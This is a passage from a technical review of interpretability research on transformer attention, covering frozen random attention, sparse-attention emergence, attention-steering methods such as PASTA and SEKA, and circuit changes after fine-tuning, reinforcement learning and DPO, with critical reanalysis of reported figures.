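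Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive at language modelling. That is generous for Wikitext, where its perplexity is a third higher than the standard model's, a difference in loss of 0.29 nats. For comparison, loss in the models of Olsson and colleagues was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. The description is fairer for FineWeb-Edu, where Frozen-QK's perplexity is 12 percent higher but it processed about 24 percent more training samples per second. The models in this comparison had at most 12 layers and read texts of 256 tokens, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

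Frozen-QK closes 69 percent of the gap in loss between MixiT and the standard model on Wikitext, and 89 percent on FineWeb-Edu. So most of the standard model's advantage over fixed mixing does not require trained query and key matrices. But the gap reflects more than the value of input-dependent attention, because MixiT also lacks the softmax and encodes position differently.

### Tasks that need no learned attention

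On several other tasks, fixed random mixing matched or beat the standard transformer:

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding with a remainder (modulo 599) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
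| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The small leads may be due to chance, but learned attention gave no large advantage. The Yelp result agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that uniform attention does almost as well as learned attention on short sentiment texts. Mixing a review's words in random proportions preserves much of the evidence about its sentiment. In the addition task, the digits to add are always in the same positions, so the model does not need to search for them.

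More heads can also make up for fixed patterns by giving the MLPs more random mixtures to work with. Increasing the number of heads from 4 to 256 raised MixiT's accuracy on parentheses from 78 to 92 percent, but made no difference on Yelp reviews.

Memorisation depended more on learned attention when Dong and colleagues used smaller networks. The standard model still memorised all the pairs, while Frozen-QK memorised 69 percent and MixiT 67 percent. The standard model had only 9 percent more trainable parameters than either, which does not easily explain the difference. Freezing the MLPs instead reduced accuracy to 19 percent, but it also halved the number of trainable parameters.

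### Sudden abilities and sparse attention patterns

Retrieval requires a model to attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that these attention patterns are hard to learn, and that some abilities appear suddenly because a model has just learned one. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, training each size from ten random starting points. Their tests included repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and completing the sentence about Mary and John from *Interpretability in the Wild*.

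The probability of the right answer stayed low for much of training and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump does not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Larger models acquired an ability earlier on average, but models of the same size acquired it at very different times, and some small ones never did.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the model from just before the jump and replaced its attention weights with those from just after it. They replaced the weights in one head at a time, chose the 16 heads where this raised the probability most, and then replaced the weights in all 16 together. This produced most of the improvement without any change to the model's parameters. In one head, the final token attended mainly to "John" before the jump and to "Mary" after it.

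This is the sufficiency test for an improvement, with an earlier checkpoint as the old model. It shows that the rest of the network could already use the new patterns. But the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so attention may have been just the last of several things the model needed to learn. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they tested, which makes a large effect more likely. Across prompts for the same copying task, the sets of chosen heads overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent expected by chance.

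The next experiments used artificial tasks, where the correct pattern is known. In one, the model is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on a fixed selection of input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. The model has to learn which input bits matter for each output. In an easier version with three relevant bits per output, the loss fell in sudden steps. At one step, two attention heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct input bits for one output.

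With eight relevant bits, the model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus for the correct positions to the matching scores:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}+c\,A\right)V$$

Here A contains a 1 wherever an input bit matters and a 0 elsewhere, and c sets the size of the bonus. With the bonus, training converged in under 1,000 steps. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had already found that slow learning of attention was a major bottleneck in small transformers, and that attention patterns were improving before the loss fell.

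The result shows that learning where to attend was the slow part of this task and that the model learned the remaining calculation quickly. But the task is an extreme case. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16, and knowing seven of the right ones gives no information about the answer, so the model gets little feedback until its attention is nearly correct. The bonus also does more than speed up the search, because it supplies most of what the model has to learn.

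A second task avoids the first of these problems. The model reads a row of coloured cells that changes repeatedly, and each new cell depends only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The pattern is simple, but longer rows made it much harder to learn. With 512 cells, the model again made no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus and converged in under 1,000 with it. With the bonus, row length also no longer affected how long the model took to start improving.

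Some of the difficulty comes from the transformer's form of attention. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned but fixed mixture of positions, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. In a transformer of fixed width, using more, smaller heads also helped on the bit task, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately.

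In both tasks the correct positions are the same for every input. An induction head has to find its target by content, because the target's position varies between texts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head forms in a minimal model grows with the square of the text's length. This suggests that length slows the learning of content-based patterns too.

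It is unclear whether the same obstacle delays more complex abilities in large pretrained models. The largest Pythia model in these experiments had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Ordinary text also has no single correct attention pattern, so researchers cannot simply add the right bonus during pretraining and measure how much sooner an ability appears.

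## Redirecting attention in trained language models

Adding a bonus to attention on the right positions greatly sped up training on simple tasks. Researchers can also add such a bonus while a trained model answers a question, without changing its parameters. If misdirected attention causes many of the model's errors, redirecting it should correct those errors.

Correlations suggest that redirecting attention might improve a trained model's performance. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long prompts and asked five small models for the code. Other sentences gave codes for other things, and some gave a false code for the river. The attention left on the right sentence, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in how much the surrounding text lowered the log-probability of the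 right code. The logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2 to 8 percent. But Liu did not intervene on attention, and a false code could mislead a model in ways other than attracting attention. In prompts without a false code, where the models did well, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent.

### Bias, rescaling and zeroing

Researchers mainly use three methods to intervene. Adding a bias b to the matching scores of chosen tokens, before the softmax, multiplies their weights by $e^b$ relative to all the others. If these tokens held a share m of a head's attention, their new share is

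$$m'=\frac{m\,e^{b}}{m\,e^{b}+1-m}$$

A bias of 2 therefore raises a share of 0.10 to 0.45.

Rescaling changes the attention weights after the softmax. It multiplies the weights of all tokens except the chosen ones by a small factor, then divides every weight by the new total so that they sum to 1 again. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, show that this is equivalent to adding a bias to the chosen tokens' scores before the softmax. A factor of 0.01 equals a bias of ln 100, or about 4.6, and raises their combined weight from 0.10 to 0.92.

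Zeroing a head (zero ablation) removes both its attention pattern and its values, so it does not test whether the head attends to the right place.

Hiding tokens completely is the extreme case of a bias, and it can itself reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a test in which two models could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were separated by up to 30,000 hidden tokens. Performance still fell by at least 7.9 percent, which suggests that attending only to the relevant text is not enough to prevent a loss. But Liu found that hiding harmless filler can be worse than leaving it visible. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code in 96 to 99 percent of cases with the filler visible and in 48 to 54 percent with it hidden. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that hiding tokens leaves between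 positions, which models never encounter in training.

### A bias towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays, gathering context and passing it to later words. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a bias of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-1B.

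The added attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behavior but does not control it.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The models are small, and the LLaMA results come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but most of the distances they tested were longer. The share of attention on function words also rose surprisingly little, by 16 to 24 percent. In a single head, a bias of 2 would have so small an effect only if function words already held about 80 percent of the attention. If they had held 20 percent, their share would have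 more than tripled. This calculation does not apply exactly to averages over many heads, but the gap suggests that the intervention needed a closer check. It is also unclear how directly the results measure retrieval, because they are reported as changes in "degradation", which the paper defines as the fading of attention with distance but also uses to mean worse predictions.

A separate experiment did measure retrieval. The models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three, which would happen by chance 25 percent of the time. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the rate at which attention fades does not predict success across models, but their figures point the other way:

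| Model | Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| LLaMA-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

Across the three models, the more slowly attention faded, the better the model did. This pattern cannot establish a relationship, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and design, but it is not evidence against one. Comparisons within each model support the paper's conclusion better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B's success rate rose from 36 to 84 percent even though its attention faded. However, a longer distance also put more space between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

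### Zeroing heads that predict errors

Attention patterns contain some information about whether an answer is right. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu et al., 2026) recorded the patterns of every head in three StarCoder2 models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, as they completed Java code. An image model compressed each pattern, and a clustering method sorted each head's patterns into types. A classifier then used these types to predict whether the completion was correct. Its accuracy was 55 to 70 percent, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

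To test whether the heads behind these predictions affect accuracy, Katzy and colleagues zeroed the ones that most influenced the classifier. They used 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result came when the largest model predicted the ends of lines, with corrections outnumbering new errors by 271, or 13.6 percent of the 2,000 completions. For text strings, the largest net gain was 112 completions.

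Zeroing random heads, or heads with little influence on the classifier, led only to a gradual decline, so the choice of heads mattered. But zeroing too many of the influential heads left every completion wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after 100 to 400 heads were zeroed, depending on the task and on which heads were zeroed first.

These results do not show that the attention patterns caused the errors. Zeroing heads helped whether their patterns pointed to a correct answer or to an error, so the classifier seems to have found influential heads rather than harmful ones. The score for ends of lines could also have risen because the model became more likely to end a line anywhere, since the right answer in that test is always a line ending. Counting how often it wrongly ends lines elsewhere would test this.

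The net gain also depends on the test set having equal numbers of right and wrong completions. If zeroing some heads corrected 371 of the 1,000 wrong completions and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 right ones, the net gain would be 271. At the same rates, a model that normally gets 90 percent right would gain 3.7 percentage points from the corrections and lose 9 to the new errors.

### A bias from a concept graph

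In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) built a graph of the concepts in a collection of passages and added a bias to the attention between words whose concepts are connected in the graph. They measured both attention and answers with this mechanism on and off. The model, flan-t5-small (77 million parameters), answered 200 questions, most of which require combining facts from several passages.

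Word pairs linked to the supporting facts received 2.76 times as much attention as other linked pairs whether the bias was on or off, and turning it on changed no answers. The learned bias averaged 0.002, while the matching scores had a standard deviation of 4.3. Duggal and colleagues then multiplied the bias to see whether a larger one would help. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

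| Bias multiplied by | Attention ratio | Answers changed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 2.76 | – | 0.188 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 100 | 2.65 | 9 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 122 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 | 2.45 | 136 | 0.111 |

A strong bias changed most of the answers, mainly for the worse, and the ratio did not rise at any bias strength. The graph connects irrelevant concepts as well as relevant ones, so strengthening all its links does not favour the supporting facts.

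A second mechanism added trained parameters that let the model attend to vectors representing the concepts themselves. It raised F1 from 0.188 to 0.221. As a placebo, Duggal and colleagues trained and tested it with concepts from other questions. F1 still reached 0.213, so 0.025 of the 0.033 improvement remained. In the larger flan-t5-base, F1 was 0.281 with either the right or the wrong concepts.

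### Correcting position bias

Redirection has been more successful when it gave a neglected passage more attention. Language models often use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, found that attention is also higher at both ends, even after they shuffled the documents. They described the attention that document x receives at position k as the sum of its relevance and a position bias:

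$$\text{Attn}(x,k)=\text{rel}(x)+\text{bias}(k)$$

Hsieh and colleagues estimated the position bias by putting the same dummy document at each position and measuring the attention it received. They then subtracted the dummy's attention from that of the real document at the same position. For example, if a document in the middle receives 0.03 where the dummy receives 0.01, and a document at the start receives 0.05 where the dummy receives 0.04, the corrected scores are 0.02 and 0.01, so the middle document now ranks higher. They rescaled the attention weights to follow the corrected scores in the last 16 of the models' 32 layers.

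They tested two models with 7 billion parameters on prompts with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after the correction, by the position of that document:

| Questions and model | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, Vicuna | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| NaturalQuestions, Tulu | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
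| SynthWiki, Vicuna | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points when the answer was in a middle document. For Vicuna on NaturalQuestions, it fell by 5.5 points when the answer was in the first document, where the original bias had helped.

The correction works because the model's attention already contains information about relevance. When the right document was in the middle of 20, Vicuna's ordinary attention ranked it among the top three for 21 percent of questions, compared with 68 percent after the correction. Part of the improvement might come from sharper attention, because there was no control that used the same document weights in shuffled order.

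Another method reorders the documents according to the attention they receive, leaving the attention weights unchanged. With 20 documents, its average accuracy was higher than that of correcting the attention weights in two of the four comparisons and lower in the other two.

### Steering attention to marked passages

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method that lets users mark the part of a prompt that matters. It multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked text by 0.01 in selected heads. To choose the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on small training sets and kept those that helped on several tasks.

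In one task, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, for example that a man used to play basketball but now plays baseball, and then asks about him. Without steering, LLaMA-7B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 58.5 percent of cases. Marking the new fact raised this to 98.8 percent, even though Zhang and colleagues had used other tasks to select which heads to steer. In another task, marking the sentence that mentions a person's occupation raised the model's accuracy at naming the occupation from 87.4 to 93.5 percent.

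Marking a passage also gives the model information about what the user considers important. As a control, Zhang and colleagues put asterisks around the same text without changing the attention, and the model scored 57.7 percent on the first task and 90.6 percent on the second. Steering therefore had an effect beyond that of the asterisks, although LLaMA-7B may not have processed the asterisks as emphasis. They did not test a placebo, such as marking the old fact or an irrelevant sentence. The results show that the model can use the right passage when its attention is directed there, but not that its original errors came from attending to other text.

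Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, repeated the tests on newer models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, both from 2025. They also introduced SEKA, which changes the key k of each marked token before the model computes the matching scores:

$$k'=k+g\,Pk$$

P keeps only the part of the key that lies along chosen directions, and g sets the strength. The directions come from comparing the keys of the same text when a question makes it relevant and when it doesn't. SEKA edits only the heads whose keys differ most between the two cases. As a control, Li and colleagues used random directions in the same heads. These are the percentages of cases in which each model preferred the new fact:

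| Model | No steering | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

PASTA's improvement on this task therefore replicates in all five models, though it is smaller in some. On the occupation task, PASTA helped four of the models but lowered Gemma3-4B's accuracy from 89.9 to 82.6 percent.

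Replacing SEKA's directions with random ones kept 79 to 95 percent of its improvement in four models and 33 percent in Gemma3-12B, so the exact directions often matter little. On average, a random projection preserves a fixed fraction of the original matching score, so adding the projection back mostly strengthens the existing match. The random-direction control doesn't test whether the location matters, because it still edits only the marked passage.

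A second experiment varied which passages received extra attention. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and applied SEKA to roughly the middle 20. Accuracy usually dips when the answer is in the middle, but with this steering it peaked there. Applying SEKA to all 30 passages slightly deepened the dip instead, so the improvement depended on where the extra attention went. In Qwen3-8B, editing only 41 to 48 of the 288 sets of keys evened out accuracy across positions without much loss at either end. PASTA replicated less well here and generally scored below the unsteered model.

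### Usable information and the heads that read it

In the successful cases, the extra attention went to text that contained the answer in a form the model could use, such as a marked fact or the right document in the middle of a prompt. Function words rarely contain the answer, and the concept graph could not separate supporting facts from distractors. More weight on an uninformative token does not help, just as attending to exactly the right object in a photograph does not help when the object's visual tokens lack detail.

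The steered heads must also be ones that read this information. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was worse at producing a requested output format when they steered every head than when they steered none. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B scored 93.1 on a pronoun replacement task without steering. Editing keys along random directions reduced the score to 90.4 in the selected heads and to 42.0 in all heads. Other heads may need the unmarked text for their own calculations. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified a group of "contextual heads" and found that models get distracted when these heads give too little attention to relevant text. Increasing that attention reduced the distraction.

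However, selecting heads is not always necessary. Guardieiro and colleagues added the same bias to the instruction's tokens in every layer and head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across 15 tasks, this worked as well as or better than PASTA and several other methods. The size of the bias may explain why selection was unnecessary. If a head gives the instruction 1 percent of its attention, multiplying the instruction's weights by 100 raises this to 50 percent, while multiplying them by 5 raises it to only 5 percent. If a head already gives the instruction half its attention, multiplying the weights by 5 raises this to 83 percent. A moderate bias therefore acts mainly on heads that already attend to the instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues also warn that too large a bias suppresses other text that the model needs to answer.

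The failed interventions usually differ from the successful ones in several of these respects at once. Dangal and Shakya, for example, directed attention to uninformative tokens in every head, so it is unclear whether the choice of tokens or the choice of heads explains their null result. A better test would apply a bias of the same size to either the passage with the answer or an irrelevant passage of equal length, using either the selected heads or the same number of random heads. None of these studies ran all four combinations in one model.

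## Activation changes after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Further training changes activations almost everywhere in a language model, whereas adding a bias to attention scores changes one quantity and leaves the parameters alone. Even if training altered only one early layer, every later layer would receive slightly different inputs and produce slightly different activations. Some of the differences between the model before and after training raise its score, some lower it and many do neither, and the size of a difference does not show which effect it has.

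Fortunately for causal tests, a fine-tuned model often stays close enough to its starting point for researchers to copy activations between the two.

### The same circuit before and after fine-tuning

Training on arithmetic can improve a model at a task that involves no arithmetic. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and end with "Box F contains the". LLaMA-7B named the right object 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the seven. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, both scored 82 percent. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67 percent.

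To find the heads responsible in LLaMA-7B, they used path patching, which replaces the signal that one component sends to another with its value on a different prompt. Working backwards from the answer, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, each at a particular token position:

1. Five "structure reader" heads collect information where the text first mentions the box in question.
2. Twenty "position detector" heads, at the label in the question, use it to encode where in the text the right object is.
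3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry this position to the last token.
4. Forty "value fetcher" heads use the position to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

With every other head mean-ablated and the MLPs left intact, these 72 heads scored 66 percent in LLaMA-7B. They scored 73 percent in Goat-7B and 72 percent in FLoat-7B, while random sets of the same size scored about 1 percent. The circuit keeps 88 to 89 percent of the tuned models' accuracy. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

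However, most of that accuracy was present before fine-tuning. Goat-7B is 16 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B, but with only the 72 heads active, its lead is 7 points. The shared circuit accounts for about 44 percent of the improvement in Goat-7B and, by the same calculation, 38 percent in FLoat-7B.

The rest depends on other heads. Goat-7B's own circuit has 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72, and scores 81 percent. Prakash and colleagues infer that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. The circuit sizes alone are weak evidence for this, because path patching ranks heads without giving a cutoff, and the researchers started with 90 heads for LLaMA-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before removing redundant ones.

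Another result from Prakash and colleagues suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. When they ran Goat-7B's 175-head circuit in the original LLaMA-7B, with all other heads mean-ablated, accuracy rose from 66 to 77 percent. That is 11 of the 16 points, or 69 percent of the improvement, and it used no parameters or activations from the tuned model, only the choice of heads. They suspect that some of the ablated heads make the right answer less likely, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the preference for the correct name.

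If so, fine-tuning may have improved the model partly by reducing this interference. Ablating the same heads in Goat-7B lowered its accuracy only from 82 to 81 percent, which fits that explanation. A direct test would measure how much these heads lower the right answer's score before and after fine-tuning.

### Copying activations into the base model

Prakash and colleagues also tested which step of the mechanism accounts for the improvement. They ran a tuned model and LLaMA-7B on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in LLaMA-7B with those from the tuned model. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs recovered the tuned models' full accuracy, while replacing the position transmitters' outputs recovered a substantial part of the improvement.

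The full recovery is less informative than it sounds because copying the value fetchers' outputs is close to copying the answer. These heads are the last in the circuit, and their outputs contain the object that the tuned model has already selected. The position transmitters provide better evidence because they carry the object's position, not the object itself. LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers still have to find the object, and they do so more often when they receive the tuned model's signal. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better signal about where to attend.

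Other patching tests, which swapped activations between prompts within one model, agree only partly. The value fetchers worked better in the tuned models than in LLaMA-7B, by up to 20 percent in Goat-7B. The position heads worked better in FLoat-7B but about the same in Goat-7B.

All these patches replaced the heads' whole outputs, so they do not separate where the value fetchers attend from what they copy. Transferring only the attention weights would separate the two. The patches between models copied outputs only from the tuned models to the base model, which tests whether the tuned outputs are enough to improve performance. Giving Goat-7B the base model's outputs would test whether its improvement depends on the new ones.

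### Steering a base model towards better reasoning

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they score far higher on mathematics than their base models. Some learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Others learn through distillation, which here means fine-tuning on solutions written by another reasoning model.

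Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the improvement by adding directions to the base model's activations. Their method has three steps:

1. A small sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features, sorts the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories. Examples are applying a known formula and stating an intermediate result.
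2. For each category, the researchers train a vector to add to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way through its layers. Training adjusts the vector so that the base model becomes more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.
3. While the base model solves a new problem, the reasoning model processes the same text. If both would choose the same next token, the base model continues unchanged. If not, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the program adds that category's vector. A small trained network sets the strength.

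On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent. Steering raised this to 95.5 percent, and the reasoning model ORZ-32B scored 97.2, so the recovered fraction is 26.0/27.7, or 94 percent. Three reasoning models in the study share this base model, which makes them easy to compare:

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovered, GSM8K | Recovered, MATH500 | Recovered, other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
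|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

Across four model pairs trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, steering recovered an average of 76 percent of the gap and affected about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11 percent for distilled models, but their individual results for the four distilled pairs average about 8 percent. The average reaches 11 percent only if QwQ-32B is included.

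They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

### How much the timing contributes

For two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, Venhoff and colleagues replaced one part of the method at a time. The fractions are averages over GSM8K and MATH500:

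| Version of the method | Recovered fraction in the two pairs |
|---|---|
| Full method | About 77% in both |
| Random category | 20–28% |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

These controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the right size improves the base model's reasoning, and they show that both the category and the position matter. But steering at the wrong position can do harm, as the negative result for the smaller pair shows, so the drop from 77 percent overstates the benefit of good timing.

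Choosing where to intervene also helps more than the figure of 5 to 12 percent suggests. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions cannot simply dictate the right answers, but by design they cover all the positions where the two models would have produced different tokens. Most other tokens in a solution follow easily from the text before them, and both models would produce them anyway.

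Suppose the base model is about to write "7 × 8 = 54" and the reasoning model would write "56". The mismatch triggers a vector at the wrong digit, which might be enough to change it. In that case the reasoning model has supplied an error check as well as a decision about which kind of step to take next. The controls only partly answer this objection. Random directions at the same positions made the results worse, but the trained vectors were optimised to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

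The 76 percent therefore measures what the base model can achieve when a trained model supervises every token. This is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the necessary steps, but it does not show how hard it is to learn when to use them. A stricter test would remove the reasoning model and train a small classifier to choose the positions and categories using the base model's own activations. If recovery stayed high, a simple rule for timing would explain most of the improvement. If it fell sharply, much of what reinforcement learning taught would be how to make the decisions that the reasoning model had supplied.

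### Heads that appear during training

To find what changes inside reasoning models, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used a gradient-based method to identify the circuit for mathematics problems before and after training. They called an attention head "emergent" if it belonged only to the later circuit. Such a head exists in both models, and it may have moved only slightly, from below the cutoff to above it.

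They tested the emergent heads in two distilled models by setting the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero. As controls, they did the same to heads found only in the base model's circuit and to heads from a circuit for trivia questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and the figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024, 1.5B model | AMC, 1.5B model | AIME 2024, 7B model | AMC, 7B model |
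|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues take the smaller model's lower scores as evidence that the emergent heads support reasoning. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 percent is one problem. On AMC, removing the base model's heads lowered the score more than removing the emergent ones. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems, and both controls raised it about as much. These results give little reason to think the emergent heads cause the improvement.

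The effect was much larger in a model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned themselves on written solutions. Removing about ten emergent heads cut its scores sharply, often to near zero. However, removing trivia heads had the same effect in the 1.5B model above, so the drop may only mean that the model needs these heads to produce coherent text.

After reinforcement learning, they found fewer emergent heads, and the number rose and fell with the reward during training. To test the heads' effect, they rescaled them in the base model. Multiplying one set of heads by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56 to 60 percent. Halving the same heads raised it to 63 percent but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3. Because both strengthening and weakening the heads raised the MATH score, greater head strength is not a convincing explanation for improvement on MATH.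 Neither scaling factor came from the trained model, so the test also does not show the effect of the change that training made.

### Stronger signals after reinforcement learning

A second study only measured the internal change. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. For each connection from the output O of one component to the input H of a later one, they estimated how much the loss L would change without it:

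$$I=-\langle\nabla_H L,\;O\rangle$$

Zhang and colleagues call the average size of I over all connections "activation intensity". On the MATH problems, measured over the longest stretch of text, it rose by 7 percent in one pair trained with reinforcement learning and by 13 percent in another. Importance was also spread more evenly over the connections. They suggest that this makes the flow of information more flexible and may explain why such training generalises well.

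The name is misleading because I is an output multiplied by a gradient, so it can rise when the activations stay the same but the loss becomes more sensitive to them. The researchers also analysed only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. This makes the comparison fairer in some ways, but it excludes every question on which training turned a wrong answer into a right one.

One of their own pairs shows that accuracy can improve without higher intensity. After training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7 to 82.6 percent, but intensity showed no consistent increase.

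Zhang and colleagues describe one of their experiments as causal. They repeated reinforcement learning on a smaller model at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated solutions are. At the lower temperature, intensity rose more and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2 percent. At the higher temperature, accuracy stalled at about 36.5 percent. But temperature also affects which solutions the model learns from, so it can change intensity and accuracy separately. Testing whether intensity itself affects accuracy would require changing the activations directly.

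Pretraining offers a more direct comparison of checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention weights from later checkpoints of Pythia models into earlier ones and noticed that many of the heads with the largest effects had become attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the query. Since that token is usually irrelevant to the answer, such a head may help mainly by no longer passing on distracting information, much as ablating certain heads helped LLaMA-7B track objects.

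Baherwani and colleagues excluded these heads to study ones with interpretable behaviour. That is reasonable for finding out what the remaining heads do, but it leaves out part of what changed, so an account based only on those heads will overstate how much of the improvement was better attention to relevant words.

### Preference training against toxic text

A plausible explanation of how training makes a model less toxic can prove inadequate when researchers measure how much of the reduction it accounts for. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium using 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

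They looked for the cause in the MLPs. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

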